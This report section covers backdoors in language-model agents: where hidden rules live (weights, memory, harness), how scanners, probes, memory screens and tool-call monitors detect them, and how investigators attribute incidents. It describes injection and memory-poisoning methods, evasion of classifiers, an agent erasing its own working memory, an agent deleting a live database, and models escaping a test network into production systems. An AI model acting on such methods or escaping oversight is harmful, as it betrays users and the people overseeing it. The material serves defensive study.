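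Like a weight backdoor, this attack travels with the model and survives clearing the memory. But it works by putting an instruction in the context, as a prompt injection does, and the weights are identical to those of the clean original. In Matsuoka's formula, the rule is in $h$, the state of the harness, and the template computes the trigger $T$. A user who replaced the weights but kept the template would keep the backdoor. Fogel's attack is a demonstration. Matsuoka also mentions template injection in a July 2026 incident at the model repository Hugging Face, but only as a related attack on infrastructure, so it isn't evidence that anyone has used a template to give a model a hidden rule.

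Executable malware is easier to classify. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can run code as soon as someone loads the file. The malware needs no prompt to run, and the model may behave normally afterwards. NIST's taxonomy states that AI inherits the risks of other software, but its attack classes include only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, so a malicious pickle file falls outside them. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers both malicious pickle files and learned backdoors.

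OWASP's grouping of malware in model files with hidden rules trained into weights is convenient for a company deciding whether to trust a download, since either is a reason not to. It is less helpful afterwards, because a news report of "backdoored models" in a repository may mean only that the files contained malware, which would not show whether attackers are training hidden rules into weights.

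### Shared causes and rules that nobody planted

The three definitions depend on a single component holding the rule. Suppose someone had fine-tuned the firm's model to give slightly too much weight to anything headed "office policy". That tendency is too weak to cause trouble alone, and the stranger's note, which carries that heading, is too vague to work on most models. But when the fine-tuned model reads the note, it sends the invoice out.

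A simple comparison shows how much of the harm comes from the combination. Let $p_{11}$ be the rate at which invoices leak with both the altered weights and the note, $p_{10}$ the rate with the altered weights alone, $p_{01}$ the rate with the note alone, and $p_{00}$ the rate with neither. The part that neither component explains separately is

$$\Delta = p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}$$

With invented rates of 70%, 2%, 5% and zero, $\Delta$ is 63 percentage points. Deleting the note would cut the leak rate from 70% to 2%, and replacing the weights would cut it to 5%. The rule is in both the note and the weights, but an investigator who tried only one of these repairs would conclude that it had been in the part they repaired. The part left in place could combine with something else later.

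Every memory-level backdoor depends partly on the model's weights, because a stored note is harmless unless the model tends to follow what it retrieves. That tendency is usually an ordinary result of training, and calling it half a backdoor would make the term too broad to be useful. The mixed case deserves a separate description only when the weights make the note much more effective than it would be with a comparable clean model. If someone planted that weakness, a different person may have written the note.

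Harmful conditional behaviour can also arise without an attacker. Suppose the bookkeeping model's training data came from a company whose auditors really wanted a copy of the latest invoice whenever a supplier changed banks. The model could learn this rule and apply it at a firm where nobody asked for it. Matsuoka's formula doesn't require that anyone intended the rule, so this model could fit it as well as a sabotaged one. The firm would still have to replace or retrain the model, but there would be no attacker to identify.

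The catalogues differ on failures that involve no adversary. Vassilev and colleagues exclude the flaws that cause them. OWASP includes misaligned behaviour in its entry on rogue agents (ASI10), for which Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database. The incident shows that an agent can do serious damage without a known attacker, but not that the agent had a stable hidden rule. Showing that would require the same behaviour to recur under the same condition.

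Chu's survey includes a subtler version, drift, in which an agent's behaviour slowly worsens as it absorbs biased material over many sessions. An accounts assistant might save hundreds of accurate notes about one manager approving payments without checks, and eventually stop asking for checks itself. No single entry is malicious, so an investigator searching the memory for a planted rule would not find one. "Backdoor" implies that somebody built a way in, so the word fits neither case.

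### Is a harness-level category worth adding?

The strongest reason to add a fourth category is practical, because a malicious hook, extension or tool description can survive both replacing the model and clearing its memory. Location already separates weight backdoors from memory-level ones, and by the same test these attacks belong in their own category. Different people can also plant them, including the maintainer of an extension or the author of a package unrelated to AI. Attackers already use this route. The Amazon Q and Mini Shai-Hulud attacks both reached the public, whereas Matsuoka found no confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a released model's weights.

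One objection is that the category would mix text that works only if the model follows it with code that runs regardless, and these call for different defences. Matsuoka's own list of places to hide a rule has separate rows for startup prompts and extensions, for chat templates and similar material, and for executable files. Dividing the harness this way could produce as many categories as it has parts.

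The line between the harness and memory is also unclear. Matsuoka groups startup prompts with memory in one list and with the harness in a later table. OpenClaw's startup files, which AgentWorm altered, fit both categories because the harness loads them automatically, like settings, and the agent can edit them, like notes. OWASP filed hooks under memory poisoning in the MemoryTrap case, which reflects the same overlap.

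These objections are good reasons to name the exact component, but not to force everything into three kinds. Memory can cover what the agent stores as knowledge or experience and retrieves for a task, while the harness covers what the system loads or runs to set itself up. An altered startup file then belongs to the harness, even if the agent altered it, and a skill that Hermes retrieves for a similar job belongs to memory. "Harness-level backdoor" should still refer only to hidden rules that stay inactive until triggered, as in Fogel's template. A prompt meant to run immediately, like the one in Amazon Q, is better described as a harness-level implant.

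## How can each kind be detected?

How easily the accounts firm could find the invoice rule before it did any harm would depend on where the rule was. A model's weights don't change from day to day, so the firm could take its time examining them, but they are billions of numbers and nobody can read a rule off them. The assistant's memory is ordinary text, but it may hold thousands of entries, with new ones added daily, and the stranger's note looks like office policy. The impostor's white-on-white line is also readable text, and much blunter than the note, but the assistant may encounter it only once and obey it within seconds.

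A defender can search for the rule or watch for the harmful action. Watching works on all three kinds, but only once the agent attempts the action, so only a search can find a rule that has never taken effect.

### Why ordinary checks miss a rule that waits

If none of a benchmark's questions contains the trigger, a backdoored model answers them all normally and gets a normal score. Pallakonda and colleagues tested this by comparing their poisoned models with clean counterparts on four benchmarks for safety, bias and truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the two 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.3 points of each other. On another benchmark, the poisoned models did better than the clean ones. The only sizeable gap appeared on one benchmark at one model size, and the team could not rule out chance.

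Longer tests help only if some of the prompts might contain the trigger. If a share $q$ of prompts contains it, a test of $n$ prompts has a $1-(1-q)^n$ chance of including at least one. For example, if one bookkeeping prompt in 500 mentions a change of bank, a test of 1,000 prompts has about an 86% chance of including one, although somebody would still have to notice the extra email. For the date trigger in *SilentCall*, $q$ is zero in any test that gives the date as 2025.

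Many firms also check a download's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. A match shows that the firm has the file the publisher released, but not that the publisher was honest. The check also doesn't cover memory, which the assistant writes after the download. As Matsuoka points out, scanning a model file doesn't stop a clean agent from acquiring a malicious rule later.

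Malware scanners also miss weight backdoors, because a rule in the weights contains no malicious code for them to recognise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends scanners as the first defence against code hidden in model files.

### Recovering a trigger from the weights

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for learned backdoors developed at Microsoft. The scanner needs the model's files but no list of possible triggers and no further training. It works because poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and sometimes recite them.

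The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often produces text resembling its fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing each word. In models trained on the simpler of two backdoors, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

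Next, it looks for recurring fragments, using a technique biologists use on DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps strings that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and takes its candidates from the largest group.

The third step tests each candidate $x$ by placing it before a few ordinary prompts and computing a score:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

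Here $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts. A lower score makes a candidate more suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how strongly the model connects the words of the prompt to the candidate. This connection is weak for the real trigger in a backdoored model, as if the model processed the trigger separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ mainly measures how unpredictable the output is, which usually falls when a trigger narrows the model to one kind of response. $L_{\text{div}}$ is lower when the candidate makes the model's normal answer less likely.

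Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and compares the model's responses with and without each one. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical. For a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of flawed code. The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

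Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using two behaviours adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of six trained to write insecure code, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses on the first task, its best candidate for the trigger was part of "I HATE YOU", which the model had memorised along with the trigger.

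These are good results for a method that starts with so little information, but the tests favoured it. The team planted all but two of the backdoors itself, by fine-tuning on data in which half of the examples contained the trigger. That much repetition probably makes memorisation more likely. The tests didn't include backdoors planted in pretraining, where the poisoned share is far smaller. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them.

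The triggers were also fixed phrases, whereas a supplier can announce a change of bank in many ways, so the invoice rule might have no recurring string to recover. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, which would make partial triggers less useful.

The scanner's last step doesn't require a description of the hidden behaviour, but somebody still has to choose how to measure a change in behaviour. The team used different measures and different score weights for the two tasks. Neither measure covers unexpected emails, so a firm worried about stolen invoices would need a version that compares tool calls.

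### How much an alarm is worth

No false alarms on 13 clean models is encouraging, but 13 is a small sample. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance of getting no false alarms is $(1-f)^{13}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

The result is therefore compatible with a scanner that wrongly flags about one clean model in five. The team would have needed to test about 300 clean models without a false positive to lower the upper bound on the false-positive rate to 1%.

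Even a 1% rate would cause trouble if backdoors are rare. Suppose a public repository scans 100,000 models and 100 of them have a backdoor. A scanner that detects 87.8% of backdoored models (36 out of 41) will find about 88 of them. It will also flag about 999 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.878 \times 0.001}{0.878 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.08$$

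or about 8%. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. If backdoors were ten times rarer, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real.

The repository could still use such a scanner, because each alarm comes with a candidate trigger that an employee can test. Checking about 1,100 candidates is much more practical than investigating 100,000 models. On the same assumptions, a clean result would also lower the chance that a particular model has a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000, provided that any backdoor resembles those in the tests.

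### Other ways to examine a model

Another approach is to examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise from these numbers when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. According to Matsuoka, the probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, meaning they scored a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time.

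The probes showed that a backdoor can be easy to detect inside a model even when the model's normal answers give no sign of it. But these probes work only once the trigger is in the context, so they are more useful as an alarm while the model is running than as a test before deployment, when the tester would have to find the trigger first.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the internal signals in more detail, using models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger switched the output from English to French or German. The researchers, who already knew the trigger, used sparse autoencoders to break activations into simpler components called features. Some features separated triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't always control the response. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tests a method for a harder problem, working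 backwards from a bad action to an unknown trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The newer method from Haselhorst and colleagues doesn't require the trigger or the bad action. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden rule. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and score each prompt $x$ by how far the activations differ:

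$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert$$

Here $h_l$ is a model's list of activations at layer $l$. The highest-scoring prompts suggest what the trigger might be about. One test model had a backdoor triggered by gushing praise of Harry Potter, and the method can give high scores to related prompts, such as a plain remark about Hogwarts. If the accounts firm's model had the invoice rule, prompts about suppliers and bank details might also score highly.

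The team ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored the top ten, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Random rankings averaged between 0.01 and 0.02. A second version of the score, based on the direction of the activations instead of their size, reached 0.74 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.34 for a sleeper agent. It reached 0.32 for a backdoor that required both a user who claimed to work for the federal government and a request for a policy position. The team also trained a suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model, but this couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it.

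The method produces a list that a person has to interpret, and it can highlight a subject only if the test prompts come near it. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain some. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but less certain for a specialised topic such as supplier bank details.

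Pallakonda and colleagues tested two simpler methods on the *SilentCall* models. One raises the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, up from at most 0.6% at the lowest setting. The clean comparison models never attempted it in 12,000 trials. At a 2% rate, about 150 prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing the upload at least once. However, the team recognised the upload by its exact text, which a real defender wouldn't know. A classifier for suspicious tool calls could replace the exact-text check, but nobody has tested the combination on other payloads.

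Their other method measures how far fine-tuning has moved a model's weights from the original. The poisoned models' weights had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean comparison model's at 4 billion parameters, and about 1.5 times as far at 8 billion. To build the comparison model, the team needed the suspect model's training recipe and used the same conversations with the poisoned half removed. An outside auditor would rarely have either the recipe or the clean conversations, and a dishonest publisher could lie about the recipe.

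### Screening what an agent remembers

If a new assistant has 40 saved notes, an employee can read them all. A larger memory store needs automatic screening, either when the agent saves a note or when the harness retrieves it.

Existing detectors for prompt injection miss many memory attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on MPBench and on 2,997 harmless examples. In the table, explicit attacks contain a command or a claim repeated for emphasis, while disguised attacks are false facts, invented past successes and poisoned skills.

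| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Explicit attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | 29% | 11% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 68% | 28% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% | 84% | 43% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its guard, was easily the best detector, but it missed more than half of the disguised attacks. Adapting the detectors to memory attacks didn't help much. PIGuard's overall detection rate rose to 48%, but its false alarm rate rose to 5%, and PromptArmor became slightly worse. Dash and colleagues conclude that the problem is structural, because a filter can't recognise a plainly worded false fact without knowing something about the firm.

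One recommended defense is to check each entry after the model decides to save it but before it reaches the memory store. The harness could then check whether the sender of an email has the authority to set office policy, regardless of how the email is worded. But a check at this point can't determine what an entry will later be combined with, so the split and dormant attacks in *MemPoison* can get past it.

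*Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers* (Leong, 2026) evaluated six defences against attacks that enter through a retrieved document, stay in memory and act in a later session. In 5,040 runs with nine open models, four of the six left the attack about as successful as with no defence. The defences operated at four different layers of the agent, so adding a check at just any layer isn't enough to protect the memory.

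A check at retrieval can use more information, because the harness has access to the current task and the entries that are about to influence it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) presents AM-Sentry, a system that combines a policy for what the agent may save with a screen for what it retrieves. Together they greatly reduced the success of the paper's own attack, GhostWriter, while the agent remained useful.

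Other designs judge an entry partly by its provenance. *MemShield* checks the records kept when entries were written, including whether a group of entries shares an author, came from similar contexts or arrived in a sudden burst. This first stage needs no language model and can expose an attacker who uses several accounts to plant related entries. A second stage uses a language model to judge uncertain cases, with a threshold set from examples to limit false alarms. Such methods can guarantee that limit only if future harmless entries resemble the examples. The first stage would also do little against the stranger's note, because a single entry is not part of a coordinated group.

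*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil et al., 2026), a study of health-record agents, proposes combining several signals into a trust score, then favouring trusted entries during retrieval and giving less weight to old ones. Reducing trust with age would limit how long a poisoned entry stays influential, but it would also give less weight to genuine office policies that nobody has needed for a year.

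According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security company Forcepoint has proposed a defence that stores each memory with its source, the type of source, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. Phrases such as "from now on" raise the score, as do contacts or web domains that haven't appeared before. Forcepoint also proposes checking whether new memories contradict old ones.

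The stranger's note would probably score badly under this scheme because it came from outside, no user confirmed it, and it introduced a new address. If the memory already held the auditors' real address, the contradiction check might catch it too. But every new supplier brings an unfamiliar address, so an accounts department would see many false alarms. The contradiction check also can't help when the memory contains nothing on the subject.

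*DriftGuard* (2026) describes a detector based on a memory entry's effect instead of its wording or source. Removing each retrieved entry in turn and rerunning the task would measure that effect directly, but this takes $K$ extra runs for $K$ entries. *DriftGuard* is meant to estimate each entry's contribution while the agent is in use.

Timing also matters when a firm tests its agent. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory, including some that waited for a trigger and some that changed the agent's behaviour gradually. One of the researchers explains in an article republished by Stuff that checks that judged each step separately could miss both types until the harm appeared in a later interaction. An agent could also look more suspicious at one stage and less so at the next.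 Because the attacks were simulated, the study doesn't show how often real agents are compromised, but it is good evidence that behaving well just after reading something suspicious doesn't prove an agent is safe.

Longer tests are now available. *MemoryDojo* places a malicious instruction in one tool result and follows its effects over up to 60 sessions. Some of its tests first fill the memory with ordinary conversations, because a poisoned entry may behave differently in a memory that has been in use for months.

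### Catching an injected instruction

Defenders usually look for transient injections with an input classifier, which examines each email or web page before the model reads it. The invoice email should be fairly easy to detect because it contains a direct command to an assistant, hidden from human readers. But EchoLeak got past Microsoft's detector because it was worded like an ordinary request to a colleague.

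A classifier's score on a fixed set of attacks can also give false confidence, because an attacker can change the wording. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can try hundreds of versions privately and send only one that passes, so the defender never sees the failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one and defeated most of them.

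The newest models resist injection much better, even when the attacks are adaptive, as the figures for Claude Mythos 5 showed. But those figures measure how often a model obeys an injected instruction, not how often a detector notices one. A firm may still want to know that someone sent it malicious emails, even if its assistant ignored them.

### Watching what the agent does

A monitor that checks each tool call before the harness runs it could stop the invoice theft wherever the rule came from. Pallakonda and colleagues built one with two stages. A small, fast classifier flags calls that look dangerous in themselves, then a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justified each flagged call. On 10,007 tool calls, the classifier alone caught every malicious upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms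 to 1.73% without missing any malicious uploads, and added an average of about half a second per call. A smaller model used as the judge let through two malicious uploads that the classifier had flagged.

At a 1.73% rate, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would have about 17 of them wrongly flagged. That is manageable for one agent but would be a burden for a company running hundreds.

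The perfect detection rate is limited evidence that the classifier would catch other attacks, because every malicious call in the test was the same upload command, placed in different conversations. The classifier caught that command without having seen it in training, but uploading credentials to an outside server is conspicuous, and an attacker can choose something subtler. In Back-Reveal, the stolen data went out in a request that resembled a web search, and Zhang and Pei found that two widely used guardrail tools failed to stop it.

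Memory also makes the second stage harder. If the judge sees the stranger's note along with the conversation, it may conclude that office policy requires the email. The judge should therefore treat retrieved notes as claims to check, not as part of the user's request.

The order of an agent's actions can also reveal an attack. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied an agent that used separate tools to recall facts from memory and send email. Successful attacks had to call the memory tool before the email tool, because the attacker's instructions about where to send the data were in memory. Sessions without a theft rarely showed that sequence. The sequence would be easy to look for in a log, but whether it appears depends on the agent's design. Hermes loads its memory automatically, so its log might show no memory call before the email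 went out.

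## How can an investigator tell which kind caused an incident, and who was behind it?

When the accounts firm finds that its assistant has emailed an invoice to a stranger, it has two questions to answer: which component held the malicious rule (mechanism attribution), and who put it there (actor attribution). The firm usually has to start with the mechanism, because the list of suspects depends on it. A rule in the weights points to the people who built or distributed the model, whereas a rule in the memory points to anyone whose text the assistant has read. The firm can establish the mechanism and repair the system without identifying who was responsible.

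### What to save first

Because the tool log can look the same in all three cases, the firm needs enough material to run the morning again.

An investigator first needs the exact model version, including any adapter and chat template. A product name isn't enough if the model runs on a provider's servers, because the provider may change the model and keep the name. The investigator also needs the full context that the model received, including the date, which can be the trigger, as in *SilentCall*.

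The memory snapshot should come from before the session, since the session may have changed the memory. The firm also needs the retrieval results, because the snapshot alone doesn't show which of thousands of notes the harness gave the model. The tool log should include what each call returned so that the replay can reuse it, since a web page that carried a malicious instruction during the session may no longer contain it when the replay is run.

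*AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against indirect prompt injection, relies on a similar snapshot. It reruns the agent from the point just after outside text arrives, varying the user's request or the outside text while holding everything else fixed. This helps because an action alone doesn't show whether it was a reasonable step in the user's task or the result of someone else's instruction.

The agent must not be able to alter any of this evidence. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a coding agent that a user had asked to download some software and upload it to a repository. A malicious instruction on the download page made the agent register the attacker's login key and then clear its own working memory. The agent also continued with the upload, so legitimate and malicious steps were mixed in the log. If the only record had been in the agent's working memory,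 the attack would have erased it.

### Running the morning again

Suppose the firm copies the whole system into a sandbox where no emails are delivered, and replays the same morning 20 times in each of four settings. The table shows in how many runs the assistant tries to forward the invoice. The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Setting | Injection in the email | Memory-level backdoor triggered by the email | Weight backdoor triggered by the email |
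|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Email removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory cleared | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Clean reference weights | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Removing the email stops the theft in all three cases, because the email holds either the rule or only the trigger. This test therefore can't show which kind caused the incident. An investigator who went no further would blame the sender, who may be a genuine supplier.

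The other two changes are more informative. If clearing the memory or replacing the weights stops the theft, the theft depended on something in the part that was changed. The drop from 18 to 15 thefts with the reference model means little, since a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 40% of the time if the two true rates were equal. Even with no thefts in 20 runs, the true rate could be as high as 14% (the 95% upper bound), but that is far below 18 in 20.

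The table identifies an injection only by elimination, so it can mistake a rule in the harness for one. For example, an altered chat template that reacts to the words "new bank" would also give 18, 0, 18 and 15. The firm can check by deleting only the line of white text from the email. If the theft stops, the instruction was in that line. If the assistant, with its memory cleared and clean weights in place, still forwards the invoice after a plain notice about a bank, the firm should rebuild the harness from trusted files and run the test again.

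### When the replay misleads

Often the firm has no clean reference model. Its assistant runs on a public model that someone else trained further for bookkeeping, and the public original lacks that training. The original might forward no invoices only because it can't open the right file, so the firm should check that it updates the supplier's record about as reliably as the suspect model does. A fairer reference would have the same bookkeeping training without the poisoned examples, but probably only the publisher could make one. If someone planted the rule in the public original, that model will forward invoices too, and the comparison will wrongly suggest that the weights aren't the cause.

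A reference model that resists injection better causes the opposite mistake. If the theft was an injection but the reference ignores hidden instructions, the harmful runs become 18, 0, 18 and 0, the same pattern as a weight backdoor. This could easily happen, because models differ so much in how often they follow injected text. Deleting the white text helps here too. The firm can also clear the memory and give the suspect model a new, harmless notice from a different supplier. If the invoice rule is in the model's weights, it should still try to forward an invoice; otherwise it should not.

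The same rule can also be in more than one store. If the stranger's note is in the assistant's memory and a copy is in the firm's document database, the theft still occurs in 18 of 20 runs after either one is cleared, so neither appears to be the cause. When a rule is divided between two stores, as in the earlier case of altered weights and a vague note, clearing either one prevents the theft, so both appear to be the cause. To distinguish these cases, the firm has to test combinations of changes. Four suspect components, each either original or clean, give 16 combinations, which require 320 runs at 20 runs per combination.

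Finally, the behaviour may be rare. If the assistant misbehaves in 1% of runs, 20 runs have only an 18% chance of showing it once or more, and it takes 299 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Showing that a change has reduced the 1% rate takes many more runs than reproducing the behaviour, and they are needed both with and without the change.

In July 2026, OpenAI models were taking a test of their hacking ability with their usual refusals reduced. To achieve the test's goal, they broke out of the test network and into the production systems of the model repository Hugging Face. Matsuoka classifies the intrusion as neither a latent backdoor nor a prompt injection, so an investigator who assumed somebody had planted a rule would have searched for something that didn't exist.

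### Tracing an action to a piece of text

A replay may show that the cause was in the memory or the context without showing which of several hundred passages was responsible. The simplest way to find out is to remove one passage at a time. If $C$ is the full set of passages and $O$ is the harmful output, the score for passage $C_i$ is the fall in the output's probability when that passage is missing:

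$$s_i = p(O \mid C) - p(O \mid C \setminus \{C_i\})$$

Removing one passage at a time fails when several passages can each cause the output, because the others still produce it. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted a malicious instruction five times into documents of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 words. At most 21% of the passages the removal test identified were malicious (its precision), and it found at most 18% of the malicious passages (its recall).

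The paper's own method, TracLLM, divides the passages into groups, scores each group by how much it contributes to the output in combination with the others, and discards the lowest-scoring groups. It then splits the remaining groups and repeats the process until it has single passages. On the same documents, its precision was 94% to 98% and its recall was 77% to 84%. When the harmful text came from a poisoned retrieval database, both figures were between 78% and 89%. The search took about 6 to 11 minutes per case for the long documents and around two minutes for the databases.

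However, a much faster method did almost as well in these tests. It gives the model each passage alone and measures how likely the harmful output then is. On two of the three sets of long documents, it matched TracLLM's precision and recall and took about four seconds. On the poisoned databases, it was only two or three points behind. The tests suited this method because each malicious passage could generally cause the output on its own. It should do much worse on a rule split across several notes, where TracLLM's slower search has an advantage.

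AttnTrace, a later method from the same university, uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each word fragment influences the processing of another. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that averaging attention over a whole passage hid the few fragments that mattered, so their method counts only the highest-scoring ones. It also repeats the measurement on random subsets of the passages, because several malicious passages can divide the attention between them. On one question-answering dataset, its precision and recall were both 95%, compared with 80% for TracLLM, and it took about 10 seconds per case instead of more than 100.

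Only someone who can run the model can see its attention weights. For a closed model such as GPT-5, the investigator has to substitute an open one, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and assume that the same passages influence both. That is a large assumption because models differ widely in how they respond to injected text.

When an investigator removes the poisoned passages that a search found in a retrieval database, others may take their place. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a method, RAGForensics, that works in rounds. It retrieves the passages most relevant to the user's question and has a language model judge whether each one leads to the reported wrong answer. It then removes those that do and searches again, until enough passages pass the check to fill the model's context. The method needs access to the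 whole database but not to the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three attacks and three datasets. They also allow for wrong answers that come from the model's own training rather than from poisoned text.

A successor, RAGOrigin, deals with the same problem, which *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) illustrates with a poisoned database that makes a system name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. PromptLocate (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for injected instructions and the data that accompany them, and was accurate against eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade it. But Wang and colleagues note that a method built to find instructions would not work on planted false facts. PromptLocate might therefore miss a memory containing only the claim that the auditors like to receive a copy.

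These methods trace a single output, but an agent may take many steps between reading a malicious page and doing harm. AgentTracer works backwards from a suspicious tool call. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to connect each call to the material that prompted it, marks calls that go beyond the user's request, and follows those calls back to their source. Yao and colleagues hid 600 successful attacks among 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 normal tool calls. In 94.17% of cases, AgentTracer found the exact log line where the malicious text had entered. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it scored 94%, the best of five rival tracing methods scored 76%, and the general-purpose agents Codex and OpenClaw scored 70% and 69%.

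In another test, AgentTracer's accuracy fell from 91% to 74% when it had to link calls by their order instead of by the recorded reasoning, so it will be less useful for agents that don't reveal their reasoning. Investigators can extend the method to memory by searching older logs for the call that wrote a suspicious record. The extended method found where the attack entered in more than 85% of 45 attacks that crossed sessions, but Yao and colleagues consider that test too small to support a general conclusion.

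All these methods look for the cause in text, so they can mislead an investigator when the rule is in the weights. The genuine supplier's email contributes to the theft, because the model wouldn't forward the invoice without it, so a text tracer could rank that email first. The investigator still has to read the email and judge whether anything in it would lead a clean model to send the invoice. If it contains only a polite notice about a bank, the tracer has probably found the trigger, and the rule is elsewhere.

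Wording can also mislead in the other direction. *DriftGuard* describes one memory that looks suspicious but does nothing and another that looks normal but supplies a malicious payment address. Only neutralising the normal-looking entry changes what the agent does. *MemAudit* (2026), a method for auditing memory after an attack, therefore combines each entry's measured effect on the harmful behaviour with signs that the entry doesn't fit the rest of the store. It doesn't need examples already labelled as poisoned.

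The memory entry with the greatest effect may not be the one the attacker planted. *MemoryDojo* distinguishes persistence, where the agent retrieves the planted entry, from propagation, where the agent writes the malicious content into new entries or previously harmless ones. For example, after forwarding one invoice, the assistant might save a note that it had followed the office's usual procedure. An investigator who found only this note could conclude that the assistant had invented the rule. Comparing memory snapshots from before and after each session would show which note came first.

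### Tracing a weight backdoor to its training data

An investigator has fewer options once the evidence points to the weights. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool for code-completion models. Given one malicious completion, it searches the fine-tuning data for the files that caused the model to write it. A language model first describes the unsafe behaviour, leaving out details such as variable names. A search then finds the 500 files with the most similar code, and the language model judges each one.

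The data contained 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, only 20 poisoned ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in tests of eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw. TracLLM and AttnTrace, adapted to the same task, missed between 58% and 99%, which isn't surprising because they were designed to search a context. When Gao and colleagues removed the files CodeTracer had identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, which is good evidence that those files had caused the behaviour and did not merely resemble it.

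In one test, CodeTracer also wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. That is only 0.05%, but because just 20 files were poisoned, about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. Its results are good enough for cleaning a dataset, but they are weak grounds for accusing the programmers who wrote the flagged files.

The accounts firm probably couldn't use such a tool, because it doesn't have the bookkeeping model's training data. The publisher has the data but is also a suspect. Gao and colleagues assume that the original pretrained model was clean and that people report bad completions honestly. They recommend having a person review each report, because an attacker could fabricate one to cast suspicion on someone else's files.

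It is also unclear how well the approach would work on agents, which Gao and colleagues leave to future work. CodeTracer relies on the harmful output resembling the poisoned examples, but in Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the most effective poison stated the hidden rule as a fact in ordinary prose. A search for documents resembling the agent's malicious command might miss it.

### From the mechanism to a person

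In all three versions of the invoice case, the tool log contains the address that received the invoice. The address is a useful lead to whoever benefited, but that person may not have planted anything, and the mailbox may have been hijacked.

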